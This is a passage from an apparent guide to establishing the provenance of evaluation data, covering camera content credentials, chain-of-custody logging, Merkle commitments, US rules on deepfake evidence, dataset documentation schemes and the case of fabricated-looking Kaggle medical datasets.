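6. A checking program recomputes the hash, tests the signature, looks up whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, and compares the issuer with a list of trusted authorities.

The program then reports how many of these checks the manifest passed. Each result in the table includes the ones above it.

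| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the rules of the format |
| Valid | The manifest is unchanged since signing, and the certificate was in date and not revoked |
| Trusted | The certificate comes from an authority on the checker's list |

A curator should require a credential to be "trusted", not just "valid", because anyone can set up their own certificate authority and produce a valid manifest. The curator also has to read the assertions, since a trusted credential may identify a picture as AI-generated. Assertions are especially useful for mixed items because they can show which edits a compatible program made, and the curator can compare these with the dataset's rule on editing. But C2PA says that a credential doesn't establish whether the recorded history is true.

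This method doesn't work nearly as well for writing. The standard allows manifests for text files, but a word processor's signature would show only that the program saved the text, which could still have come from a chatbot in another window.

### Which cameras can sign

By late 2026, several cameras could sign their pictures, though often only for certain customers or in a special mode. In May, Canon began offering news organizations a C2PA system for its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, at first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Google has built C2PA into the camera of its Pixel phones. In September, Apple announced its own system, Apple Reference Image, which is an optional mode of the main camera on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026).

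Apple's system moves the signature closer to the light. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each camera sensor generates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. In reference mode, the sensor signs the raw pixels before they reach the rest of the phone, so other software has no chance to replace them first. If the user later wants a viewable picture, Apple's servers check the signature, process the raw data as little as possible and sign the result. (Gregory has long campaigned for cameras with such features, and Apple briefed him before the launch.)

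Every reference image carries the same Apple signature. This protects photographers' privacy, but it also prevents a curator from using the signatures to show that 1,000 pictures came from 1,000 different people.

Camera signatures may also have the weakness that Valsorda suspects in 256-bit elliptic curves, because version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (January 2026) allows only RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms in certificates.

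### Signed photographs of screens

None of these systems stops someone from photographing a generated picture on a good screen. The sensor records real light, the hash matches and the signature is valid. It would be correct to label the photograph as taken by a camera but wrong to label it as showing a real scene, and most tests of image detectors depend on whether the scene was real.

Developers raised this objection to Apple's design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple runs a private AI model on the raw data to check for signs of fraud, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't say whether the check covers photographed screens.

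Measuring depth can expose many recaptures. Liu and colleagues used phones with a sensor that measures the distance to each part of a scene, and had a program estimate the same distances from the picture alone. The two sets of distances roughly agree for a real street, but not for a street on a television, where the picture suggests depth and the sensor measures a flat surface. The method was about 95% accurate on an iPhone 14 Pro and 74% accurate on a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus. It can't catch a forged contract on a screen, because a real contract is flat too. The sensors also work only up to about eight meters.

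A forger who uses recapture has to set up a screen and photograph each fake separately. That effort may discourage somebody who wants to flood a social network, but it protects a small evaluation set much less, because one paid contributor could make 30 recaptures in an afternoon.

### The Nikon certificates

Sometimes a flaw in the camera itself makes its signatures unreliable. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new software that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. According to Nikon, users requested a certificate through its cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. Within days, photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure function. It would accept an image from a camera without C2PA and sign the combined result as authentic, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve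 the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then used the flaw to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to a customer email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. New users could not install certificates during the suspension, but cameras that already had one could still sign. Later that month, Nikon invalidated every certificate it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* adds that the company told customers not to use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of origin.

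Revoking the certificates invalidated the credentials on honest photographers' pictures as well as on Horshack's pug image. Z6III pictures that a curator collected in early September could have passed every check, but their certificates became invalid weeks later. C2PA lets a camera or program store confirmation that a certificate was valid at the time of signing, but this doesn't show whether the certificate was revoked later. Curators therefore need to check certificates again before each release of a dataset.

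Other devices besides the Z6III have this kind of problem. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed that compromised Android phones, including Pixels with C2PA's highest security rating, can sign AI-generated images. A valid signature is good evidence that an image was not edited after signing, but its strength as evidence that a camera took the picture depends on the device and on what researchers have since learned about it.

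### Missing credentials and watermarks

Some AI developers mark their generators' output, but an unmarked picture may still be AI-generated. One kind of mark, a C2PA credential, identifies a picture as AI-generated. OpenAI uses the C2PA standard, as Gregory mentions, but social media platforms routinely remove credentials when they resize or compress a picture.

Another kind is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as Google's SynthID. A watermark can survive some of the copying that removes a credential. But Livernoche and colleagues point out that watermarking works only if developers cooperate, apply it consistently and make it robust to later processing. Suppose 10% of a curator's candidate pictures are synthetic, and 60% of those carry a watermark the curator can read. After the curator removes the watermarked pictures, 4.3% of the rest are still synthetic.

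The lack of a camera credential is no more informative. Most authentic photographs have none, because few cameras attach one and many platforms remove it. If 2% of the authentic candidates and none of the synthetic ones had a credential, 10.2% of the pictures without one would be synthetic, compared with 10% of all candidates. A curator who rejected every picture without a credential would lose 98% of the authentic ones.

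A watermark doesn't always mean that a picture is synthetic, because C2PA also uses watermarks to link pictures to their manifests. If a platform has stripped a photograph's manifest, the watermark can lead to a stored copy of that manifest. If there is no watermark, a fingerprint computed from the picture's visible features can be used instead, but it may match a similar picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. The recovered manifest describes the original file, so a resized copy won't match the hash in the manifest, and the curator should try to obtain the original.

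### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

| | Dated archive copy | Witnessed creation | Signed capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Strong for older English prose and ordinary photographs, weak for translations | Strongest, if the witness is independent and attentive | Strong against later editing, weaker on whether the scene was real |
| Cost | Low, even for thousands of items | High for each item | Low for each picture, if contributors already own suitable cameras |
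| Representativeness | Past material only, much of it probably in training data | Current, but small and made in artificial conditions | Current, but limited to owners of certain devices and of little use for text |

Combining these methods helps because their weaknesses differ. If a photographer uses a signing camera and a companion confirms the scene, a recapture is much harder to pass off as an original photo. For text, an evaluator can take most of the set from an archive and add a few hundred witnessed items from the current year. If a system scores about the same on both parts, the archive's age is probably not distorting the result much. If the scores differ, the cause could be age, leakage or the artificial setting of the witnessed items, and the evaluator will need more current material to find out which.

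## Chain of custody after collection

Evidence of an item's origin is useful only if the item in the evaluation set is still the one the evidence describes. Even if a supervisor watched a student write an essay, someone could later have replaced the file, tidied its prose or attached the wrong label. Forensic investigators face the same problem with seized phones and hard drives, so they keep a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it.

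### What forensic standards require

The main international standard, ISO/IEC 27037 (ISO/IEC, 2012), gives guidelines for four activities. An evaluator can adapt all four to a recording.

| Activity | In an investigation | For an interview recording |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Find and document whatever may hold evidence | Note which recorder holds the interview and who used it |
| Collection | Take the device away | Take the recorder or its memory card |
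| Acquisition | Copy the data and document the method | Copy the original file without opening it in an editor |
| Preservation | Protect the data from change | Store the file read-only and record its hash |

The European edition (ISO/IEC, 2016) has an annex on the minimum documentation for transferring evidence, because it is easy to lose track of an item during a transfer.

In the United States, NIST's *Digital Evidence Preservation* (IR 8387) is a guide for people who run evidence stores. It covers physical storage media, digital files and material the police produce themselves. NIST's broader guidance on managing evidence covers transfer and disposal and includes a sample custody form. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86), by Grance, Chevalier and colleagues (2006), is for organizations that investigate their own computer incidents. They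 divide the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting, and tell readers to consult management and lawyers before applying the advice.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) publishes more practical instructions. Its *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* covers computers and storage media but not mobile devices, which have a separate document. A curator whose interviewers record on their phones needs that document instead.

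### One recording from intake to scoring

Suppose a hospital wants to test software that summarizes conversations with patients. One test item is a 20-minute interview that a nurse recorded, and its label states whether the patient reports chest pain. A careful curator could handle it like this:

1. A custodian copies the original file, makes the copy read-only and computes its SHA-256 hash. The custodian also records the nurse's name, the recorder's serial number and the nurse's signed account of the interview, then gives the nurse a receipt showing the hash.
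2. The custodian gets a trusted timestamp under RFC 3161, an internet standard. This involves sending the hash, but not the recording, to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result as a token, which proves that the file existed by then.
3. Whenever the file changes hands, the custodian logs the sender, recipient, time and method, and the recipient recomputes the hash.
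4. Any edit or conversion produces a new file with a new hash. The log links it to the previous file and names the program, version and settings.
5. A doctor listens to the recording and signs a record containing its hash and the label. Anyone who corrects the label signs a new record that gives a reason and refers to the old one, which stays in the log.
6. Before each test run, the scoring program recomputes the hashes of all recordings and label records, and stops if any has changed.

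After a month, the log might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Date | Person or program | Action | Hash of resulting file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Custodian | Received the original from the nurse and timestamped it | 7c1e… |
| 5 March | Technician | Silenced the patient's name | b20f… |
| 5 March | Technician | Converted the audio to the test's format | 41d9… |
| 9 March | Doctor A | Signed the label "no chest pain" | 41d9… |
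| 16 March | Doctor B | Changed the label to "chest pain", because the patient mentions "tightness" | 41d9… |
| 2 April | Scoring program | Checked the file before the run | 41d9… |

A dishonest custodian could rewrite the log as well as the file. To prevent this, each entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so changing the entry for 5 March would change the hash of every later one. If the custodian timestamps the newest entry every week, nobody can rewrite older entries without detection. The timestamp tokens are signed, and their signatures need renewing like any others.

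### Committing to a private test set

The publisher of a private test set can't release the items for others to check, but can publish a single hash that commits to all of them. The usual method is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four items x₁ to x₄:

h₁ = H(x₁, s₁), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

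H is the hash function, and each s is a long random string called a salt. Without the salt, an outsider could guess a short item, such as a yes-or-no label, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

The publisher announces the root and the number of items before testing begins. To prove later that x₃ belonged to the set, the publisher reveals x₃, s₃, h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone can then compute h₃ from the item and its salt, h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, and the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄. If that root matches the published one, x₃ was in the set. The other three items stay secret. Doubling the number of items adds only one hash to the proof, so a set of 4,096 items needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

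Once the publisher has announced the root, an outside auditor can choose item numbers at random, and the publisher must produce those items without substituting better ones. But the root doesn't prove that the publisher used this set to compute a score. It also doesn't stop a publisher from preparing 20 sets, timestamping a root for each and later mentioning only the most flattering one, so the announcement has to come before the results.

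### A synthetic file that passes every check

Like a single hash, a full custody record shows that an item hasn't changed since intake, but not that it was authentic when it arrived. Suppose a nurse who is short of time skips an interview and makes the recording with a voice generator. Even if the custodian receives the file and follows the procedure perfectly, the custody record won't show that the interview never took place.

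| Check | Result for the synthetic file | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Matches | The file is the one the nurse delivered |
| Timestamp | Valid | The file existed by 3 March |
| Transfer and conversion log | Complete | The test version comes from that file |
| Signature on the label | Valid | A doctor heard the recording and chose the label |
| Merkle proof | Valid | The recording belonged to the committed set |

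The label may be right, since the invented patient does mention chest tightness, but the claim that the test measures performance on real patients is false. Synthetic files pass these checks as easily as authentic ones, so the checks don't change the contamination rate. If 5% of the recordings are synthetic at intake, 5% of those that pass will be synthetic.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar problem in a US criminal case. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a person in Texas was indicted because of it. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used generative AI. Either way, even a perfect record of the government's handling of the material would have started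 too late to cover the fabrication.

A custody record makes a fake easier to deal with once someone discovers it. If a nurse confesses to supplying a fake recording, the curator can find every other recording the nurse supplied and every score that depends on them. The timestamp may also become more valuable with age. In 2031, a timestamp from March 2026 will prove that no generator released after that month made the file, and old web archives are useful for the same reason.

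To learn whether the interview took place, the curator needs evidence from before intake. The hospital's appointment records, a witness, or a recorder that signs its files would help. The custodian can store this evidence with the recording and hash it too, but hashing won't make a weak statement more reliable.

### How US courts authenticate digital evidence

American courts usually require little proof that a recording is authentic before admitting it. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what that party says it is. The judge only has to conclude that a reasonable jury could find the item authentic, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it.

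Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since December 2017, let a party replace a live authentication witness with a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generates, such as a server log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, and the certificate typically states that the copy's hash matches the original's. The party must give the other side notice and a fair chance to object.

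A certificate under Rule 902(14) therefore has the same limit as the hospital's custody log, because it can show that a copy is exact but not that the original is genuine. Rule 902(13) has a slightly different limit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that certifying a computer's output does not prevent an objection that the output is unreliable.

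Courts can also admit a recording with hardly any custody history. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes *State v. Amyda*, a sexual abuse case under Iowa's similar state rules. The victim had received a video of the abuse, but the police never found the device that recorded it or established the file's digital history. The Iowa Supreme Court still held that the trial court had properly admitted the video, because the victim recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defense pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

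The victim's testimony was more useful than a general opinion that the video looked real, because she could compare the video with specific things she knew. Evaluators rarely have a witness like that. A contractor who reviews 500 recordings of strangers can only say whether they sound plausible.

### Proposed rules on AI-generated evidence

The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for items that one side calls deepfakes. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated the item, at least in part. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge of the events would not ordinarily meet this higher standard, because the witness can mistake a good fake for the real thing.

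The draft is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted yet because courts had seen few such disputes, but it kept working on the text so that a rule would be ready if needed. It discussed the subject again with a panel of technical and legal experts in Boston on 15 October. Five days later, Brinsa described the text as a working draft that the committee had not approved.

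A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns acknowledged AI output, such as a program's conclusion that two artworks are similar. If a party offered such output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The committee revised the rule in May but did not seek another round of comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible effective date more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

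The case for waiting rests partly on a survey of federal judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who replied (45%), 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording in their court as a deepfake. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued since 2020 that courts already have the tools they need (Starling Lab, 2026). But the survey counted challenges, so it can't show how many fakes went unchallenged.

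The existing rules leave authenticity to judges, juries and cross-examining lawyers. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier criticize the premise that people can tell genuine media from synthetic, or at least recognize when they can't (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). At the October meeting, Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. If she is right, courts will have to rely more on where recordings came from and who has handled them.

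### Why a benchmark needs a higher standard

The outcome of a trial may depend on one disputed video, and the opposing party has good reason to look for faults in it, whereas a benchmark can have 10,000 items that nobody disputes. The scoring program also can't give a doubtful item less weight, as a jury can, unless the evaluator builds that in.

If each of 10,000 items had a 51% chance of being authentic, all of them would meet the "more likely than not" standard, yet about 4,900 would be synthetic. Rule 901(a) sets an even lower standard. If each item had a 99% chance of being authentic, the expected number of synthetic items would be 100. Reducing that number to ten would require an average probability of 99.9%.

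Averages can hide a risk that many items share. Suppose ten suppliers contribute 1,000 items each, and each supplier has a 1% chance of having faked everything. The expected number of synthetic items is 100, but about nine times in ten there are none, and otherwise there are at least 1,000. Checking a few items from every supplier is a better defense than checking many items from one.

Evaluators can still borrow from the legal proposals. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested listing facts that could support a deepfake challenge, including missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, the lack of an original file, gaps in custody, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa points out that at most two of the full list's eight facts concern what a person can see or hear in the item. A curator can use most of the list to decide which items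 to investigate, but shouldn't wait for someone to challenge an item, because an evaluation set usually has no one in that role.

### Insider substitution

An item's custodian is the person best placed to replace it. A custodian who controls the files, the hash list and the log can change all three so that they still match. An employee who wants a particular system to do well might leave the recordings alone and change some labels to match that system's wrong answers.

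The remedy is to keep some of the evidence where the insider cannot alter it. The nurse's receipt shows the original hash, and the timestamp authority signed that hash with the date. An insider can get a valid timestamp for a replacement file, but not one dated 3 March. Publishing the Merkle root, or leaving a copy of the hash list with another organization, protects the whole set in the same way.

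If someone substitutes an item before it is first hashed, later hash checks won't detect the substitution, so the custodian should compute the hash while the contributor is present. An insider with signing rights can still sign a dishonest label change, but the record will include a name and a reason that a reviewer can question. The curator should also hash the scoring program, because altering it can change a score without changing any item.

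### Format conversion

Converting a recording from WAV to MP3 or editing the title stored in the file changes its hash, even if nobody can hear the difference. A changed hash alone doesn't show whether someone made a harmless conversion or replaced the whole interview.

This is why the custodian keeps the original. In the early days of photographic evidence, judges often took a similar precaution by requiring the negatives, according to the forensics researcher Hany Farid in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025). With a digital original and a saved conversion script, a reviewer can rerun the conversion and compare the result with the test file. If the program gives slightly different output each time, the reviewer can instead compare the decoded sound, using a tolerance the curator set in advance. For lossless formats, the decoded sound should match exactly.

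Someone other than the technician who edited the recordings should listen to the original and edited versions of at least a sample of them, because the log may not list every change. For example, a technician who silenced a patient's name might also have cut a sentence about chest tightness, and the log would show only "silenced the patient's name".

### Deletion requests

The patient may later withdraw consent, and European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. The curator then has to find the original, the edited copies, the transcripts and the backups. A good custody log makes this much easier, but the curator may also have to delete some of the log's entries.

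If the publisher erases x₃ and its salt but keeps h₃, anyone can still verify the other items against the old Merkle root. Once the salt is gone, nobody can test guesses about the recording against h₃. But the ordinary file hash in the log has no salt, so a person who kept a copy of the recording could match it to the entry. That hash may still count as personal data, especially if the entry names the patient, and the hospital should get legal advice before keeping it.

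After an item is deleted, nobody can exactly reproduce a score from the old set. The curator should publish a new version of the set with its own root, log the date and reason for the removal, and rescore important systems on the remaining items. Consent forms can explain which records will remain after a withdrawal.

### Cost and what to adopt

Hashing and timestamping recordings takes very little computing. Ten thousand 20-minute mono recordings at 48 kHz and 24 bits take up about 1.7 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A computer can hash them all in a few hours, and one timestamp on a Merkle root can cover the whole collection.

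The main burden of logging transfers is staff time. If each entry takes five minutes and each of the 10,000 recordings changes hands three times, logging them separately will take 2,500 hours. Logging them in batches of 500, with a list of hashes for each batch, will take five hours. Separate entries make sense only for items that someone handles differently from the rest.

The easy steps are enough for a small research set, but the others are worth the effort for a high-stakes set, such as one used to decide whether a company may release a model.

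| Step | Small set | High-stakes set |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | One read-only copy and a backup | A further copy with an independent organization |
| Hashes | Check before every run | Check before every run, including the scoring program |
| Timestamps | One for each released version | One for each batch, on the day it arrives |
| Log | One entry per batch, with saved conversion scripts | Linked entries, with separate ones for unusual items |
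| Label changes | Dated history with names and reasons | Signatures from the annotator and a second reviewer |
| Merkle root | Only if the set is private | Published before testing |
| Evidence of origin at intake | Contributor's name and a short statement | Independent evidence, with spot checks of every supplier |

Money should go to evidence of origin before any of the more elaborate cryptography. If the hospital has a few thousand dollars left and its recordings came from contractors it barely knows, it should pay someone to contact a random sample of patients and ask whether the interviews took place.

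## Dataset documentation and what it can prove

Many evaluators download datasets that somebody else assembled, and all they know about a dataset's origin is what they read on the download page. Researchers have designed several standard forms for describing where a dataset came from. A completed form records the creator's claims and gives users something to check, but the claims may still be false.

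### What the main schemes ask about origin

The best-known scheme, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, has seven groups of questions, on motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The collection questions are the most likely to reveal synthetic items. They cover how the creator acquired the data for each item, whether the creator observed it directly, got it from people's reports or inferred it from other data, and whether the items date from the time of collection. An honest creator who had generated a tenth of the items could hardly answer without mentioning it. But the scheme predates ChatGPT and has no direct question about generative models. A creator who collected student essays without wondering whether the students used AI could answer every question truthfully and still publish a dataset containing synthetic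 essays.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements in 2018 to document language datasets. In a data statement, a dataset's creators describe the speakers or writers, the annotators, and when and where the speech or writing was produced. These descriptions require a human author, so wholly synthetic text would leave an obvious gap in the statement, but a person's draft rewritten by a chatbot would not.

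Google's Data Cards template, from 2022, addresses synthetic data more directly by including "artificially generated" in its list of collection methods. That option works well when the dataset's creator made the synthetic items, but it doesn't help when contributors submitted them without saying so.

Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset in a file that software can read. The core format covers the dataset's creator, license, files, file hashes and structure. Its responsible-AI extension adds fields for how and when the creator collected the data, who annotated it and which automatic tools helped. In version 1.0 of the extension (2024), the suggested collection types include surveys and web scraping, but not generation by a model. Software can therefore find every dataset that lacks a collection date, but it can't find every dataset with synthetic items,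 because creators have no standard place to declare them. Schema.org, the vocabulary Croissant builds on, already has a suitable property called digitalSourceType, whose values distinguish camera captures, model output and mixtures of the two.

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) replaced a 2015 checklist and has 27 items. Several items cover where the data came from. Researchers should name the source, such as a trial or a registry, give the dates when patients entered the study, and state the number and location of the clinics. They should also explain "how and when" they measured each predictor, in the wording of a completed *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*.

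| Scheme | Question most likely to reveal synthetic items | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | How did the creator acquire each item's data? | AI use by contributors |
| Data statements (2018) | Who wrote or spoke the text, and when? | Human drafts rewritten by AI |
| Data Cards (2022) | Which collection method did the creator use? | Synthetic items the creator doesn't know about |
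| Croissant responsible-AI extension 1.0 | How and when did the creator collect the data? | Synthetic items in general, unless the creator volunteers the information |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Which clinics did the patients attend, and when? | Invented clinics and dates |

TRIPOD+AI may be the hardest of these schemes to satisfy with made-up data, even though it has no question about whether the patients exist. Someone who collected patient records can easily name the hospital, but someone who invented them has to leave the name blank or give a hospital that a reader can call to check.

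None of the five has a standard question about how much AI help contributors were allowed or how the creator knows that the items are what they seem to be.

### The Kaggle stroke and diabetes datasets

Kaggle is a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a dataset for others to use in machine learning. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking there for clinical prediction data when he noticed he could not tell where some of the most popular datasets came from. He and three other researchers examined two of them, the Stroke Prediction Dataset and the Diabetes Prediction Dataset, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026). Both are tables in which each row is supposed to be a patient.

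The team checked the available documentation for the two datasets against nine TRIPOD+AI items. It scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), with no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. The team also analyzed the rows for signs of poor quality, then traced published models built on either dataset.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies, by first authors in 32 countries. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Eleven models had become computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when the study appeared in June 2026. The researchers also found evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited another. Some of that evidence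 comes from the modelers themselves. One article described a model as destined for a hospital in Indonesia, and in another the modelers wrote that they were deploying theirs in a heart clinic. Nobody has shown that a particular patient was harmed.

The score of zero rates the documentation and can't show whether the data are genuine. Real hospital records uploaded with a blank description would also score zero, while forged records could score nine if the description named a hospital, some dates and a blood test. The zero does mean that nobody outside can test the claim that the rows describe patients, which is reason enough not to base medical advice on them.

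### Signs of fabrication

The tables themselves also provide evidence. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Hospital records normally have many missing values because staff skip tests and patients skip questions.

Both oddities could have innocent explanations. Whoever prepared the tables might have deleted the incomplete rows. Duplicates are also unavoidable when a table has more patients than possible combinations of values. Eight yes-or-no columns and eight age bands allow only 2⁸ × 8 = 2,048 different rows, so 5,000 real patients would produce at least 2,952 repeats. The stroke dataset, however, also includes body mass index, a finer measure that two people will less often share. No file came with a note on how its creator had prepared it. Even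 a short one would have let readers test these explanations.

Gibson and colleagues concluded that they could not verify the authenticity of either dataset. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup* (2026) quotes *Nature*'s report that the researchers suspected fabrication. This does not show that a generative model made the data, because a person could have typed the rows, drawn them from a random number generator, or copied and altered real records. The datasets are therefore not confirmed cases of synthetic contamination. They matter here because a dataset made by a language model could have spread through the literature in the same way.

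The origin of a dataset can be unclear even when the data look clean. Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, used a public table of 1,000 records with no missing values or duplicates. They report that they could not determine from its documentation whether the records are real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic. They also had to infer from the measurements what some of the five disease labels meant. They therefore treat the table as a benchmark for comparing methods and disclaim any conclusions about real patients.

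This is how a user should handle an undocumented dataset. Their network reached 94.3% accuracy and a random forest, an older method, reached 95.5%, which is a fair comparison of two programs on the same table. They claim more than this in one place, where they take the clear separation between the disease groups as a sign of "real biological signal". A program that generated the records from textbook descriptions of each disease would produce the same separation, or perhaps a clearer one.

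### How citation made weak data look established

When Gibson and his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, raised their concerns online about one stroke paper, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. He wrote that the dataset's continued presence in the literature showed that it was commonly accepted.

The 25 articles would be evidence that the dataset is authentic only if the researchers who used it had checked. If researchers who need a stroke dataset never check whether this one is real, they are just as likely to use it if it is invented, so their use of it is not evidence of authenticity, no matter how many of them use it. The count is also one-sided. Researchers who check, have doubts and choose other data usually publish nothing about it, so the number of visible users can only grow.

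The models also appeared in 86 review articles. Barnett told Retraction Watch that this had "a kind of laundering effect", since few readers of a review go back to the original data. Some authors also supplied their own origins for the stroke data. Two papers attributed it to clinics in Bangladesh, while others named clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization or electronic health records from McKinsey & Company. A reader who saw only one of these papers would have found a definite and plausible source, because the contradictions show up only when the papers are compared.

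The journals did not need to prove fabrication to retract the papers. The *Retraction Note* for Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), published in *Scientific Reports* in April, states that the journal retracted the paper because the authors could not supply further information about the dataset's provenance or accuracy. The *Retraction Note* for Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) followed in May on similar grounds. All authors on both papers disagreed with the retractions. By July, according to QUT, journals had retracted seven articles based on the two datasets, about one in 18 of those the team had found.

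Retractions did not stop people from using the data. In early July, a new preprint justified its choice of the stroke dataset by calling it "widely adopted" and noting its use in more than 100 research articles. The figure came from Barnett's work on why nobody should use the dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

### The facial droop photographs

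Barnett also found a Kaggle collection of 1,024 pictures, "Facial droop and facial paralysis image", which researchers had used to train programs to recognize strokes from faces. The uploader described the pictures as showing different patients, but they included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo and several copies of photographs of other film stars. Many showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by a stroke. In *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, an openly hostile account, the blogger Smut Clyde (2026) quotes the uploader's note that the pictures came from Google Images and were meant for an experiment in image generation.

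That note alone should have ruled out medical use. Most of the pictures were real photographs, so even a perfect detector of synthetic images would have passed nearly all of them. The problem was the label "stroke", which no doctor had confirmed.

Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, and Kaggle left it up. He then used a reverse image search to match four of the pictures to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*, some of them apparently of a child. The journal complained about copyright, and by July 2026 Kaggle had removed the collection. On 29 June, *Scientific Reports* retracted one of the papers based on the collection, partly because nobody could verify the dataset through its original source any longer.

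The removal solved the copyright problem but made the documentation worse. The old address now returns an error with no explanation, so someone who has a copy of the pictures or finds the address in a paper can't learn there what was wrong with the pictures. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it notifies the uploader, but did not answer a question about how it informs a dataset's users.

### Separating a statement from its evidence

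A dataset's documentation might state that patients at three clinics wrote its messages. The clinics' server logs, a letter from each clinic, or a patient who remembers sending a message would be evidence for that statement. Most documentation schemes collect statements but have no separate place for evidence, so a careful creator's form can look much like a careless one's.

A completed checklist can be even further from the evidence. In the completed *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, the entry for the definition of predictors gives only page numbers in the authors' manuscript. These help a reviewer find the passage, but the passage is another statement by the authors rather than evidence.

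Good documentation at least records who vouches for the labels. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a 2026 study of eye photographs, lists the original source, labeling procedure and license of each public dataset it uses. It states that the datasets' creators, not the study team, produced the expert labels. For one dataset, it notes that a single reader graded each eye, with no report of anyone resolving doubtful cases, so readers can see how much those labels depend on one person's opinion.

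### A record for each item

A description of a whole dataset can't show which items are doubtful. "Mostly human-written, with some AI editing" may accurately describe a set of 10,000 texts, but it doesn't identify the edited ones. An evaluator who wants to leave those out, or score them separately, needs a short record for each item.

The example below documents an invented item, a patient's message in a test of triage software. It separates each statement from its evidence.

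| Field | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Message 0417, version 2 | File hash in the custody log |
| Creator type | An adult patient, writing about their own symptoms | Login to the clinic's website, and an appointment two days later |
| AI help allowed | Autocorrect and translation, but no drafting or rewriting | The dataset's written rule |
| AI help declared | Autocorrect only | The patient's answer by phone, with nothing to confirm it |
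| Dates | Written 14 May 2026, collected 2 June 2026 | Website log and custody log |
| Evidence of origin | The patient remembers sending the message and described the same symptoms | Signed note by the nurse who phoned on 9 June |
| Label source | "Urgent", chosen separately by two doctors without AI | Signed label records from a supervised session |
| Later edits | A program replaced the patient's name and village | Saved original and editing script |
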